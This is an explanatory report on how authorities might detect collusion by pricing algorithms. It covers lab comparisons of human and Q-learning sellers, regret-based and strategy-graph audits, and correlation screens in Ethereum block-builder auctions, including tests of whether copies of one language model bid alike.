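To learn whether high prices are a sign of AI, researchers need to compare them with the prices people set in the same market. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a game simple enough for both people and algorithms to play. Sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was no more than 4. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. People played three games, each against new opponents, and each round had a 5% chance of being the game's last. The algorithms were Q-learning programs that had trained against each other beforehand. In mixed markets, people faced the program that had done best on a measure combining profit with how hard it was to exploit.

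The table gives the average market price, with the people's games combined.

| | People only | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

Pairs of algorithms charged close to the monopoly price, well above the 2.84 that pairs of people charged even in their last game. In markets with three sellers, the difference disappeared with practice. By their last game, people averaged 2.40 and algorithms 2.26, with no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.98).

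The comparison between pairs of people and pairs of algorithms is uneven. People played 53 rounds in total, whereas the two-seller algorithms trained so slowly that they would still have been choosing at random more than a third of the time after 100 million rounds. People's prices were also still rising from one game to the next, although algorithms' prices remained higher in two-seller markets when Werner doubled the number of games.

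These comparisons are between averages, but an investigator needs a rule that classifies a single market with a known error rate. Suppose the rule flagged any two-seller market with an average price above 3.5. Werner's pairs of people formed only ten independent groups, so even if none of them had exceeded 3.5, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A rule based on the average price would be nearly useless for markets with three experienced sellers.

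How prices move after a disturbance might reveal more than their level. Werner's chosen algorithm charges 4 if everyone charged 4 in the last round, or if everyone charged 1, and otherwise charges 1. If one of two such programs charged 3 by mistake, both would charge 1 in the next round and return to 4 in the round after. People used a variety of strategies, so a market that always recovered in this way would look suspicious. But once two of these programs have settled, neither ever cuts its price, so they charge 4 in every round, as two people who trusted each other would.

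Other experiments differ even on whether an algorithm raises or lowers prices. In Normann and Sternberg's *Hybrid collusion* (2021), one of three sellers was an algorithm with a fixed rule that copied its rivals' behaviour, and the market became more collusive than one with only people. In Werner's three-seller markets, a single self-taught algorithm seemed to lower prices, though the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.07). Normann and Sternberg found no significant effect on collusion from having an algorithm among four sellers, or from telling people that they faced one.

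*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The programs tended to cooperate less than people and often used different strategies. An unusually high price is therefore not a reliable sign that machines are involved.

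Real sellers may also combine human and machine decisions. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people could hand their pricing to a collusive algorithm, or take its advice and overrule it. Prices were lower in both cases than when people set them alone, although participants delegated between 45% and 86% of the time. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, found that human sellers adjusted their prices to an algorithm's recommendations, so the resulting pattern comes partly from the algorithm even though a person chose every price.

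### Three explanations for one price path

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost nothing to supply. A shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units a week. Competing shops would charge 4 and earn 32 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge 6 and earn 36 from each. If one shop charges 4 and the other 6, the cheaper one earns 40 and the dearer one 24. An investigator has both shops' closing prices for six weeks:

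| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shop B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Most people would first explain this as **punishment**. A undercut B one morning in week 2, B matched the cut within hours, and both stayed at 4 for two weeks before going back up. A gained a few hours of extra sales but lost about 4 a week for two weeks, so it has learned not to try again. Calvano and colleagues interpreted their programs' behavior this way.

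**Synchronised experiments** could produce the same prices without any strategy. Suppose each shop's program has no data on the other shop, tries both prices, and keeps the one that has earned more on average. If both programs happen to try 6 in week 1 and 4 in weeks 2 and 3, each records a profit of 36 at the high price and 32 at the low one, and goes back to 6. Because they always changed prices together, neither has a record of the 40 it would have earned by charging 4 alone.

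Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, worked out when pricing programs that see only their own prices and profits end up charging high prices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both programs follow the same kind of rule with no randomness in it, they always end up at the high price. If they experiment at random but gradually stop, they sometimes do. If both keep experimenting, they never do in the long run, because each repeatedly cuts its price while the other doesn't and learns that this earns more. A ban on programs that react to competitors' prices would not prevent the high prices in the first two cases.

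**A wrong demand model** is the third explanation. Here each program estimates how its sales depend on its own price, without accounting for its rival's price, and calculates the most profitable price. It has sold 6 units at a price of 6 and 8 units at a price of 4, so it estimates sales as 12 − *p*, for which the best price is 6. A shop that cut its price alone would gain two units of sales for every unit of price, but the program estimates a gain of only one because its rival's price fell at the same time. Calvano and colleagues call the result "collusion by mistake" and credit Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) with showing that revenue-management systems can go wrong in this way.

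Sales figures would hardly help, because all three explanations imply almost the same weekly sales. Two managers setting prices by hand could also have produced the record in any of these ways. Or they could have agreed to charge 6, and the agreement broke down for two weeks.

### What an experimenter can do

An experimenter could tell the three explanations apart by rerunning the market from the end of week 6 with A forced to charge 4 for a week. If B has learned to punish, it drops its price to 4 within hours. If B is comparing average profits, its average at the high price falls only from 36 to 33.6, which is still above 32, so B stays at 6. If B is estimating demand, its sales fall to 4 units, and it recalculates and charges about 5.33 the following week.

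The forced cut would not be conclusive on its own, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got a similar response by forcing a price up. They needed further tests, which an outsider could not run either. They gave each program a new partner and calculated the program's best reply from the partner's complete strategy. They also ran 1,024 pairs of programs with random, untrained tables. Prices returned to their old level after 70% of disturbances, compared with 99% for trained pairs, so some of what looks like punishment would appear even in programs that had learned nothing.

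An outside investigator must wait for an event that directly affects only one seller, such as a pricing error or the failure of a shop's supplier, and must then show that the rival responded to the changed price rather than to news of the event. One such episode is weak evidence, and the investigator cannot repeat it with a different rival. Regret audits, which check a seller's own record for missed profit, do not require such an event, but they test something narrower. An authority that obtained a seller's program could run all the laboratory tests on a copy, but it would already know that a program had been setting the prices.

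## Audits that test a seller's record for missed profit

A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given its rivals' prices, while a colluding seller passes up profit it could make today by undercutting its rivals. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, built an audit on this difference. A seller passes if no systematic change to its past prices would have earned it noticeably more. An authority can audit one seller at a time, whatever its rivals are doing, without reading anyone's code. Hartline and colleagues saw little use in reading the code, because a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave. They also distrusted tests on simulated inputs, because a program might behave well only while being tested, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

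### Calibrated regret

In learning theory, regret is the profit a decision-maker missed by not choosing differently. Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, is what a seller missed by not replacing each of its prices with the best substitute for that price. A replacement rule might be "charge 8 whenever you charged 10, and change nothing when you charged 6". For a seller with unit cost *c*, the average missed profit per round is

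*R*(*c*) = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [(σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*) × *x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *p*ₜ is the price in round *t*, and *x*ₜ(*p*) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price *p* in that round if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. σ is a replacement rule, and "max" picks the most profitable one.

Because the audit replaces each price separately, it accounts for what sellers know about demand. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays, so their prices rise and fall together without any collusion. The audit therefore tests the weekday price against weekday demand.

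A simpler measure, which compares the seller's record with the best single price, can miss collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, but both charge 0.66. One of them can recognise customers who would never pay more than 0.50, and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned that seller more than these two prices did, so it has no regret by the simpler measure. But it would have earned more by replacing every 0.66 price with 0.60, so its calibrated regret is positive.

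### Plausible non-collusion

Suppose a seller can charge either 8 or 10 per unit. It charges 10 and sells 5 units a week, but at 8 it would have sold 10 units. Whether it missed any profit depends on what each unit costs the seller.

| Unit cost | Weekly profit at 10 | Weekly profit at 8 | Missed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

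The two prices are equally profitable when 5 × (10 − *c*) = 10 × (8 − *c*), that is, when the cost *c* is 6. The seller passes if its cost is at least 6 and fails otherwise.

An authority usually knows only a range of possible costs for a seller, so Hartline and colleagues calculate the seller's regret at every cost in the range and use the lowest. They call a seller "plausibly non-collusive" if its regret approaches zero over time for at least one cost in the range. The seller in the example fails if the authority knows that the cost is between 3 and 5, but passes if the range is 3 to 7, even if its true cost is 4 and it is colluding.

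Supplier invoices might correct this false negative, but more sales data would not, because a colluding seller with a cost of 4 and an honest seller with a cost of 7 can produce identical sales records. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because authorities have never been able to know what human sellers are thinking either.

The audit also assumes that the seller's cost stays the same. A petrol station that adjusts its price to a changing wholesale cost could show some regret whatever fixed cost the auditor assumes, even if each day's price was the best available. An auditor would have to subtract the wholesale cost first.

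### Data beyond prices

The auditor needs to know the seller's prices, how much it sold, and how much it would have sold at prices it did not charge, so public price records, such as those for German petrol stations, are not enough. In auctions for contracts, the other bids show whether a higher bid would still have won, and Chassang and colleagues used this evidence in their screen for rigged contracts. A shop's records contain no similar evidence about prices it did not charge.

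In Hartline and colleagues' solution, the seller's program chooses its prices partly at random and logs the probability of each. Suppose it charges 8 in a random tenth of rounds and sells 10 units each time. For each of those rounds, the auditor divides the 10 units by the probability of 0.1 to get 100, and counts every other round as zero. The average over all rounds is 10, the correct estimate of sales per round at a price of 8. The probabilities are process records that only the seller has, so an outsider cannot run the audit without the seller's cooperation.

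The 2024 version required the program to give every possible price some chance in every round, so an honest shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 would fail. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement. For a price the seller never tries, the auditor now assumes the highest sales that the record allows. Since raising a price does not increase sales, this is the quantity sold at the nearest lower price the seller did try.

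The auditor gives sellers the benefit of the doubt about costs but not about demand, which can be harsh. Suppose the seller in the example could also have charged 9 but never did. The auditor assumes that it would have sold 10 units at 9, as it did at 8. Charging 10 then looks like the best choice only if the cost is at least 8, so the seller would fail with a known cost of 7.

If a seller has not logged its probabilities of choosing each price, an auditor can estimate them from the prices it charged within a short period, as long as its pricing program changes slowly. Nobody has yet designed a test for whether the program changes slowly.

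### How many rounds the audit needs

Both versions come with a guarantee, provided the number of rounds is at least

*T* = 2 × (*kp̄*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)² × ln(2*k*²/α).

Here *k* is the number of possible prices, *p̄* is the highest of them, *r* is the regret the authority tolerates, and π is the smallest probability the program gives to any price it uses. A seller whose regret at its true cost is no more than *r* then passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. (In the 2025 version, both figures include the pessimistic assumption about untried prices.)

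Suppose the authority tolerates regret of 5% of the highest price and sets α at 5%. A seller that chooses between two prices with equal probability needs about 146,000 rounds, or nearly 17 years if it sets a price every hour. With ten prices, the least likely chosen 1% of the time, the number rises to about 6.8 billion. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and a sharper analysis might reduce them. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues acknowledged that the audit needs many rounds and suggested it for online markets with very frequent transactions.

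### Simulated sellers

The 2024 paper reported no simulations. The 2025 paper simulated two sellers that used a simple form of Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in many laboratory markets. Their costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and they chose from 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95. The researchers ran the market 100 times, for a million rounds each. The sellers usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 they would charge in the most profitable competitive outcome.

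At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012 per round. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, an authority that knew the cost would have failed the seller, but one that thought 0.3 was possible would have passed it. The seller's program was using the true cost, but had settled on a price that would have suited a seller with higher costs.

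This demonstration shows how the audit can fail, but not how often. It also left out the full audit's step of adding a margin for statistical error to the estimated regret before comparing it with the threshold. These programs chose a random price in 1% of rounds, so each of the less favoured prices had a probability of about 1 in 1,900. At 95% confidence, the published formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, in a market where nobody could charge more than 0.95. An authority that followed the full procedure would have failed every seller, including any that were competing.

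### Conduct and identity

Even with unlimited data, the audit would not reveal who or what set the prices. An AI agent that has found the most profitable response to its rivals' prices passes, but so would a person or a fixed rule that charged the same prices and kept the required records. A shopkeeper with a cost of 4 who charges 10 out of habit fails. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that a seller who charges too much out of ignorance looks the same as one who does so deliberately to get its rivals to raise their prices.

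Hartline and colleagues see little problem with an audit that fails sellers for optimising badly, because firms buy pricing algorithms to raise profits and good ones are readily available. Expecting good optimisation is reasonable for software but would be unfair to a shopkeeper. If the audit were used to detect agents, it could even mislead, because a capable agent that competes is less likely to fail than a careless person who also competes.

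The audit also cannot fully identify how a program is designed to behave. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to install a program that colludes or one that competes, and then uses it forever. If the toss selects the competing program, the seller's record passes, and no amount of data can reveal that the toss could have selected the colluding one. Hartline and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2025 and concluded that an audit has to judge what happened in the market.

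The most contentious part of the definition is that it holds rivals' prices fixed. If a seller avoids a price cut because it expects a rival to match the cut within minutes, the auditor still counts the forgone gain as regret. Hartline and colleagues intend this to catch tacit collusion, which US law allows. Courts have struggled to find a workable remedy for it. In 1988, Judge Breyer asked how one could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit gives authorities a standard they could check, but lawmakers would have to impose it. The audit would also miss some coordination, since *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a profitable kind that adds no regret beyond that of an honest market.

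### Tests that compare distributions

Hespanhol and Aswani's 2020 test for collusion requires less information from the seller. It needs only both sellers' prices and a measure of outside shocks to demand, and it allows competing sellers to make mistakes. The authority assumes a form for the demand function, then finds the version that makes the observed prices look as competitive as possible. It then measures how far each pair of prices is from a competitive equilibrium. If the sellers are competing, these gaps should follow an exponential distribution, with many small gaps and a few large ones.

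Hespanhol and Aswani simulated one competing pair and one colluding pair at each of eight sample sizes, from 10 observations to 500. The test raised no false alarms and missed collusion only with 10 observations. They designed it for a false-positive rate of 5%, but with only eight competing pairs, the actual rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The simulated competitors made exactly the type of mistakes that the test assumes.

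Another weakness is that the test does not take the size of the gaps into account, even though the average gap with 500 observations was about 3.3 under collusion and 0.05 under competition. The test estimates the average gap from the same data and then checks only the shape of the distribution, so colluding sellers would pass if their gaps happened to have the right shape, however large the gaps were.

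Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) describe a test in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that needs only two sellers' prices and simulated prices to compare them with. They simulated two Q-learning programs with a million combinations of settings, such as how fast each program learns and how often it experiments. There was only one combination in which neither designer could gain by changing their own program's settings. With those settings, the programs chose a random price 28% of the time and charged only slightly more than the competitive price. The researchers therefore regard steadier, higher prices as possible evidence that the designers coordinated.

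The proposed tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of one seller's prices are 2 or less, compared with 30% of the other's, the difference at a price of 2 is 0.3. The authority would check whether the two sellers' prices are noisy, similar to each other and close to the bottom of the range, as the simulated competitors' prices were.

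Carissimo and colleagues published this as an outline, without error rates or exact thresholds for "noisy" or "close". The usual error rates for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would not apply, because a seller's successive prices are not independent. Any steady price, even a competitive one, also counts as inconsistent with their competitive benchmark, so two shopkeepers who rarely change their prices would not match it. The proposed test could help identify how someone had configured a Q-learning program, but only if the authority already knew that both sellers used one.

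### Strategy graphs

If two programs have settled on the same high price, a record of a million rounds may show only that after both charge that price, both charge it again. It would not show how either responds to a price cut. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) describe a price record as one path through a policy, which is the complete set of a program's responses. Their audit, published in August, examines the responses that the path leaves out.

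The authority needs a fixed copy of each seller's program that it can run, but not the code, the training data, or any prices or sales from the market. The authority gives the programs every possible combination of last round's prices and records the prices they set next. The results form a strategy graph, in which each combination is a point with one arrow to the combination that follows it.

Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, medium or high price, which gives nine combinations, and draw an arrow from each combination to the one that follows it. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine arrows lead to both sellers charging the low price. In one collusive equilibrium, both usually charge the high price, but if either does anything else, both charge the low price for a round and then return to the high one. Seven arrows therefore lead to the low-price combination, and the other two,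 from the low-price and high-price combinations, lead to the high-price one. The punishment creates a bottleneck, which an auditor can see without knowing which prices are high.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured this in all 101 equilibria of the three-price game. They then examined 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs that chose from 15 prices and compared each measure with the share of the possible gain from collusion that the programs captured.

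| Measure | Average in competitive equilibria | Average in fully collusive equilibria | Correlation with collusion among learned programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most starting points whose route passes through one point | 1.0 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| Arrows leading directly to the usual outcome | 6.8 | 2.5 | −0.67 |
| Average steps to the usual outcome | 0.85 | 1.96 | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.67 means that the bottleneck measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in collusion. The correlation was similar with a different learning algorithm (0.66) and for pairs of programs that had not trained together (0.69). Eschenbaum and Meylahn set no cutoff between competitive and collusive graphs, so the audit's false-positive rate and statistical power can't be calculated yet. They also warn that a bottleneck may come from an arbitrary response to prices that rarely came up in training.

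The audit misses sellers that punish a price cut by charging the low price forever. Most arrows in their graph lead to the low price, so the graph looks competitive, even though the sellers would keep charging the high price as long as neither cut it. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, 27 involved this punishment. The learned programs rarely behaved this way.

More sellers and longer memories would make the audit much harder. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of one round have 225 combinations to check, but three sellers that remember two rounds have more than 11 million. A program that keeps learning may also have changed by the time the authority finishes. The authority would also have to verify that the copy it examined was the program setting prices in the market.

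## Ethereum block auctions: honest bidders who look coordinated

A regret audit examines one seller's record at a time, so it ignores whether sellers' bids move together, which is one of the oldest signs of a cartel. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, turned that sign into a test. If firms compete, their bids should be independent once an investigator has accounted for all the cost information the firms share. Bajari and Ye applied this and a related test to construction firms that seal road surfaces in the American Midwest. Two pairs, drawn from three firms, failed at least one test, and authorities had already sanctioned the owners of all three for rigging bids. But when Bajari and Ye added two industry experts' beliefs about normal markups, they found competition almost certain, because collusion implied markups that the experts considered implausible.

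AI adds another reason to look at correlation, because two firms that use the same AI model might bid alike without any agreement, and the similarity could reveal the shared model. But to recognise unusual similarity, an investigator must know how similar independent bidders' bids normally are. Xu and colleagues measured this in July 2026, in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, using a live market, the auctions that decide who assembles each new Ethereum block.

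### Who bids for a block

Ethereum is a public ledger that records payments and trades in batches called blocks, one about every 12 seconds. For each block, the network picks a proposer from participants who have locked up at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency. The proposer can choose which transactions go into the block and in what order, which is valuable because a trade can be more profitable just before or after another one. Most proposers sell this job to specialists called builders, who arrange transactions into a block and offer the proposer a payment for using it. The highest offer wins, so colluding builders would want to keep their bids low, unlike a road-building cartel, which wants to bid high.

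An intermediary called a relay checks the blocks and passes on the best valid offer. *Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) compares the process to an ascending auction, in which the relay keeps announcing the highest bid and builders keep revising theirs. Up to 5,000 candidate blocks may compete for one place. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of blocks that went through MEV-Boost, software built by Flashbots, at over 92.5% in December 2025. Flashbots' *Overview* estimates that using MEV-Boost can raise proposers' rewards by more than 60%.

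Relays publish the bids. Flashbots' *Relay Fundamentals* describes an interface for retrieving data about the blocks a relay has received. Each builder bids under a lasting identity, so an outsider can follow it through thousands of auctions. Xu and colleagues knew of no other free, public and live market where outsiders could track both buyers and sellers this way. The Glamsterdam upgrade is meant to build block sales into Ethereum itself, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported in late November that the main network had no date for it yet.

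The data cover 24 days and contain 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in 5,408 auctions. Ethereum adds about 7,200 blocks a day, so the data cover roughly 3% of the auctions in that period.

### From bids to residual correlation

All builders bid more for a valuable block, so their raw bids rise and fall together whether or not they collude. Residual correlation is the correlation that remains between two builders' bids after accounting for the public information that affects both. To calculate it, an investigator predicts each bid from that information, subtracts the prediction from the actual bid to get a residual, and correlates the two builders' residuals across the auctions they both entered.

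Here is an invented example with two builders and four auctions, in thousandths of an ETH:

| Auction | Predicted bid | A's bid | B's bid | A's residual | B's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 52 | 52 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 90 | 89 | 91 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 58 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 80 | 81 | 79 | +1 | −1 |

Each builder's residuals average zero, so their correlation is

ρ = Σ *r*ᴬ*r*ᴮ / √(Σ(*r*ᴬ)² × Σ(*r*ᴮ)²) = (4 − 1 + 4 − 1) / √(10 × 10) = 0.6.

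The two builders' raw bids have a correlation of 0.996, nearly all of it due to the value of the blocks. The correlation of 0.6 that remains after accounting for block value might come from collusion, a shared program, or information that both builders had and the investigator lacked.

Builders have plenty of such information. In the real auctions, public information left 44.5% of the variation across bidders unexplained. Trading programs called searchers look for profitable trades and, according to Zhang and colleagues, send them privately to some or all builders. A builder who receives a profitable trade can afford to bid more, and so can every rival who receives it.

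Rivals' bids can also move together when their blocks share no transactions. Canidio and Pahari obtained losing blocks from about eight minutes of auctions in December 2024. Two competing trading bots, apparently associated with different major builders, valued the same opportunities almost identically. Their transactions supplied about 60% of the fees in the blocks where they appeared. When a price jumped on an outside exchange, both bots would have offered more, so both builders could have raised their bids within the same few seconds.

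### The false-positive floor

To keep false positives at 5%, a screen has to set its threshold at a correlation that only 5% of innocent pairs exceed. Xu and colleagues call this threshold a floor, because the screen cannot flag pairs below it, even if they really are coordinating.

They first calculated the floor for every pair of bidders that had met in at least 1,000 auctions. But many of the most similar pairs were one company bidding under two names, which is legal and common in this market. So they removed the pairs that two independent sets of labels assigned to the same operator, then the pairs that tended to bid at the same moment.

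| Pairs included | Floor |
|---|---|
| All pairs with at least 1,000 shared auctions | 0.91 |
| Without known same-operator pairs | 0.81 |
| Also without pairs that bid at the same moment | 0.50 |

If innocent bidders' residuals were independent, the threshold could be far lower. Over *N* shared auctions, about 95% of correlations would fall within 1.96/√*N* of zero by chance, which is 0.014 for 20,000 auctions. Screening 164 pairs at once would require a higher threshold, about 0.026, to keep the chance of any false flag at 5%. The floor of 0.50 to 0.81 is 20 to 32 times that higher threshold.

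The multiple is too large for this data, because no pair had anywhere near 20,000 shared auctions. Xu and colleagues also estimated the threshold from the data by repeatedly shuffling the residuals and recording the largest correlation that arose by chance. This gave 0.088, so the floor is about six to nine times what sampling error requires for their data. The larger multiple would apply to a future investigator with a longer record, who would have less sampling error but the same floor.

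The floor is also uncertain. Only 164 pairs had enough shared auctions, so before any were removed, the top 5% consisted of about eight pairs, and a few companies with undiscovered second identities could raise the floor substantially. This is a real possibility because the labels covered only 9 of the 39 bidders over the 24 days and identified seven same-operator pairs. In a separate calculation, removing known same-operator pairs lowered the floor only from 0.916 to 0.905. The remaining pairs are simply those that no label connects. Nobody has verified that they were innocent, and any collusion among them would also raise the floor.

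The timing filter could cause the opposite error. It treats simultaneous bids as a sign of shared equipment, an assumption Xu and colleagues did not prove. Honest rivals reacting to the same price jump might also bid at the same moment, and removing them would make the floor look too low. The true figure for independent companies could lie anywhere in the range, or somewhat outside it. But at 0.50, a screen would still have to ignore most of what investigators would normally call strong evidence.

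### Why a longer record does not help

Sampling error shrinks as the record grows, so the floor might fall too. To test this, Xu and colleagues took the 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and recalculated their correlations using random subsets of those auctions. This varied the record length while keeping the pairs the same, whereas simply comparing short and long records would have compared different pairs.

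| Auctions used per pair | Correlation exceeded by 5% of pairs | Same figure after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

Shuffling breaks any link between two bidders, so the last column shows sampling error alone. With a longer record, that error fell by more than four-fifths, while the actual correlations hardly moved. The similarity between bidders is therefore real, and more data only makes the estimate of it more precise. These 55 pairs had not gone through the cleaning described above, so the table is evidence of how the floor behaves but not of how high it should be.

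To adjust better for common influences, Xu and colleagues subtracted the five strongest patterns shared across all bidders, which together accounted for 85.8% of the variation. The floor was still 0.825 afterwards, and the correlation that chance alone could produce rose from 0.114 to 0.233. Adjusting for private information about which builder received which trades might work better, but relays don't publish it in their bid data.

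### Coordination that no single record shows

Comparing bidders is difficult in this market, but examining them separately can be worse. Xu and colleagues proved that some profitable coordination changes only how bidders' actions vary together, leaving each bidder's own record the same as it would be under competition. Coordination of this kind is observationally equivalent to competition for any test applied to one record at a time, so such a test flags coordinating bidders just as often as innocent ones.

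The proof covers any test that uses only one bidder's bids or prices, such as a variance screen applied to one seller. Audits based on calibrated regret also use information about the demand the seller faced, so Xu and colleagues examined them separately. In every simulated case, coordination added no regret beyond that of competing bidders with the same spread of bids, but the researchers have not proved that this always holds.

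The result does not cover tests that compare bidders, such as Bajari and Ye's independence test, Chassang and colleagues' screen, and tests that measure the spread of bids within a tender. *Missing Bids* uses the same approach as Chassang and colleagues' screen and derives limits on how much of the bidding could be competitive, while allowing for very general kinds of private information. Such tests can in principle detect coordination that is invisible in a single record, but nobody has shown that they would detect this kind in a block auction.

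Xu and colleagues report no real case of such conduct between separate companies. They estimate that if it stayed just under the floor of 0.50, it could cost proposers about 0.5% of their revenue with two coordinating bidders and 4.6% with five. At the uncleaned floor, these figures roughly double. Ordinary cartels may well leave traces in each member's own prices, as the perch sellers did.

### Two copies of one model

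In the other part of the study, Xu and colleagues examined whether sharing an AI model makes bidders alike. They gave 20 language models from 19 developers the same series of orders to bid on. Each model bid under three sets of instructions, which made 60 bidders. Each order had six visible features, including its size, its urgency and market volatility.

The strictest analysis predicted each bid from all six features, their squares and their combinations, and tested the predictions on rounds not used in fitting. The researchers then correlated the residuals of 60 pairs that shared a model and 1,710 pairs that did not. They repeated this at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, with 200 rounds at each.

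| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

The headline result comes from a randomness setting of 0.3, the only one where the interval excludes zero. The effect's decline as randomness rises is well supported (*p* = 0.002), and there is no sign of it at 1.0, a common default. The effect also varied between developers, from 0.17 to −0.05. The models were mostly small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the figures may not apply to the agents that firms use now.

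The result also depends on what the investigator knows. When the analysis accounted only for an order's size and the market's volatility, the correlation at a temperature of 0.3 was 0.110 for the same model and 0.023 for different models. Some of that extra similarity came from the orders themselves.

Other evidence supports the idea that copies of a model behave alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to answer open questions, such as naming a city. When the task rewarded two participants for giving different answers, pairs of people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, but two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. Matches were rarer between different models and at higher temperatures.

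Different models can behave very similarly on other tasks. Xu and colleagues contrast their near-zero figure with *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between model families in forecasting. They attribute the difference to forecasts having a right answer that every competent model approaches, while bids do not. Good forecasters are also surprised by the same events, which would make their errors similar even if they had nothing else in common. So a high correlation between two AI systems need not mean that they share a model.

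If innocent bidders were independent, a similarity of 0.053 would be detectable. For one pair chosen in advance, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find it 80% of the time with about 2,800 auctions, or about nine hours of Ethereum blocks. But against a floor of 0.50, it is about a tenth of what a screen would need to flag the pair, and a longer record would not change that. Two builders who installed the same model would become only slightly more similar, and their existing similarity was already much larger and far more variable than that increase.

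This comparison combines two separate measurements, because block builders do not run language models. Language models are a poor fit for live trading on Ethereum because a winning bot has to react within milliseconds, and a call to a model in the cloud takes several seconds (Wu, 2026, *AIDA*). A slower market might have a much lower floor, and the correlation between copies of a model could be useful evidence there.

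Wu also found a better way to detect AI's influence from public records, by comparing 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with the activity of Ethereum trading bots. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to about 67% of its usual level, and it rebounded on the third day. Existing bots kept trading as usual, and the release of programs unrelated to trading did not fall. This suggests that people were using AI to write the bots but not to run them. The method works because an outage directly affects only those who depend on the service, whereas a price jump affects everyone. However, it can only detect AI use across a population, not at a particular address, because an address that released nothing that day may have had nothing to release.

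### Counting decision-makers

Correlation mostly reveals shared operators, so Xu and colleagues propose using it to find them. An authority would estimate how many independent decision-makers a market has without first deciding whether any are colluding.

The test used a single day for which labels identified 24 same-operator pairs. A randomly chosen same-operator pair had a higher residual correlation than a randomly chosen other pair 95% of the time. Because the 24 pairs came from only six operators, the 95% interval for that figure runs from 75% to 99%. With a threshold of 0.80, the method found 23 of the 24 pairs and had an apparent false-positive rate of 5.4% among the other pairs.

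Even that error rate produces many doubtful flags. The day's data included 48 builders, who form 1,128 possible pairs. If the method had scored every pair, it would have flagged about 60 with no known connection, alongside the 23 correct ones. Some of the 60 might be undiscovered same-operator pairs, because the labels covered only half of the builders. One of the two sets of labels identifies builders only by the blocks they have won, so it cannot cover a builder that never wins.

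The count greatly affects how competitive the market looks. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all market shares, where 1 means a monopoly. Xu and colleagues calculated it from how often each bidder held the highest bid.

| Unit counted | Number | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized rivals with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding identities | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
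| Operators, from labels | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Operators, from labels and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

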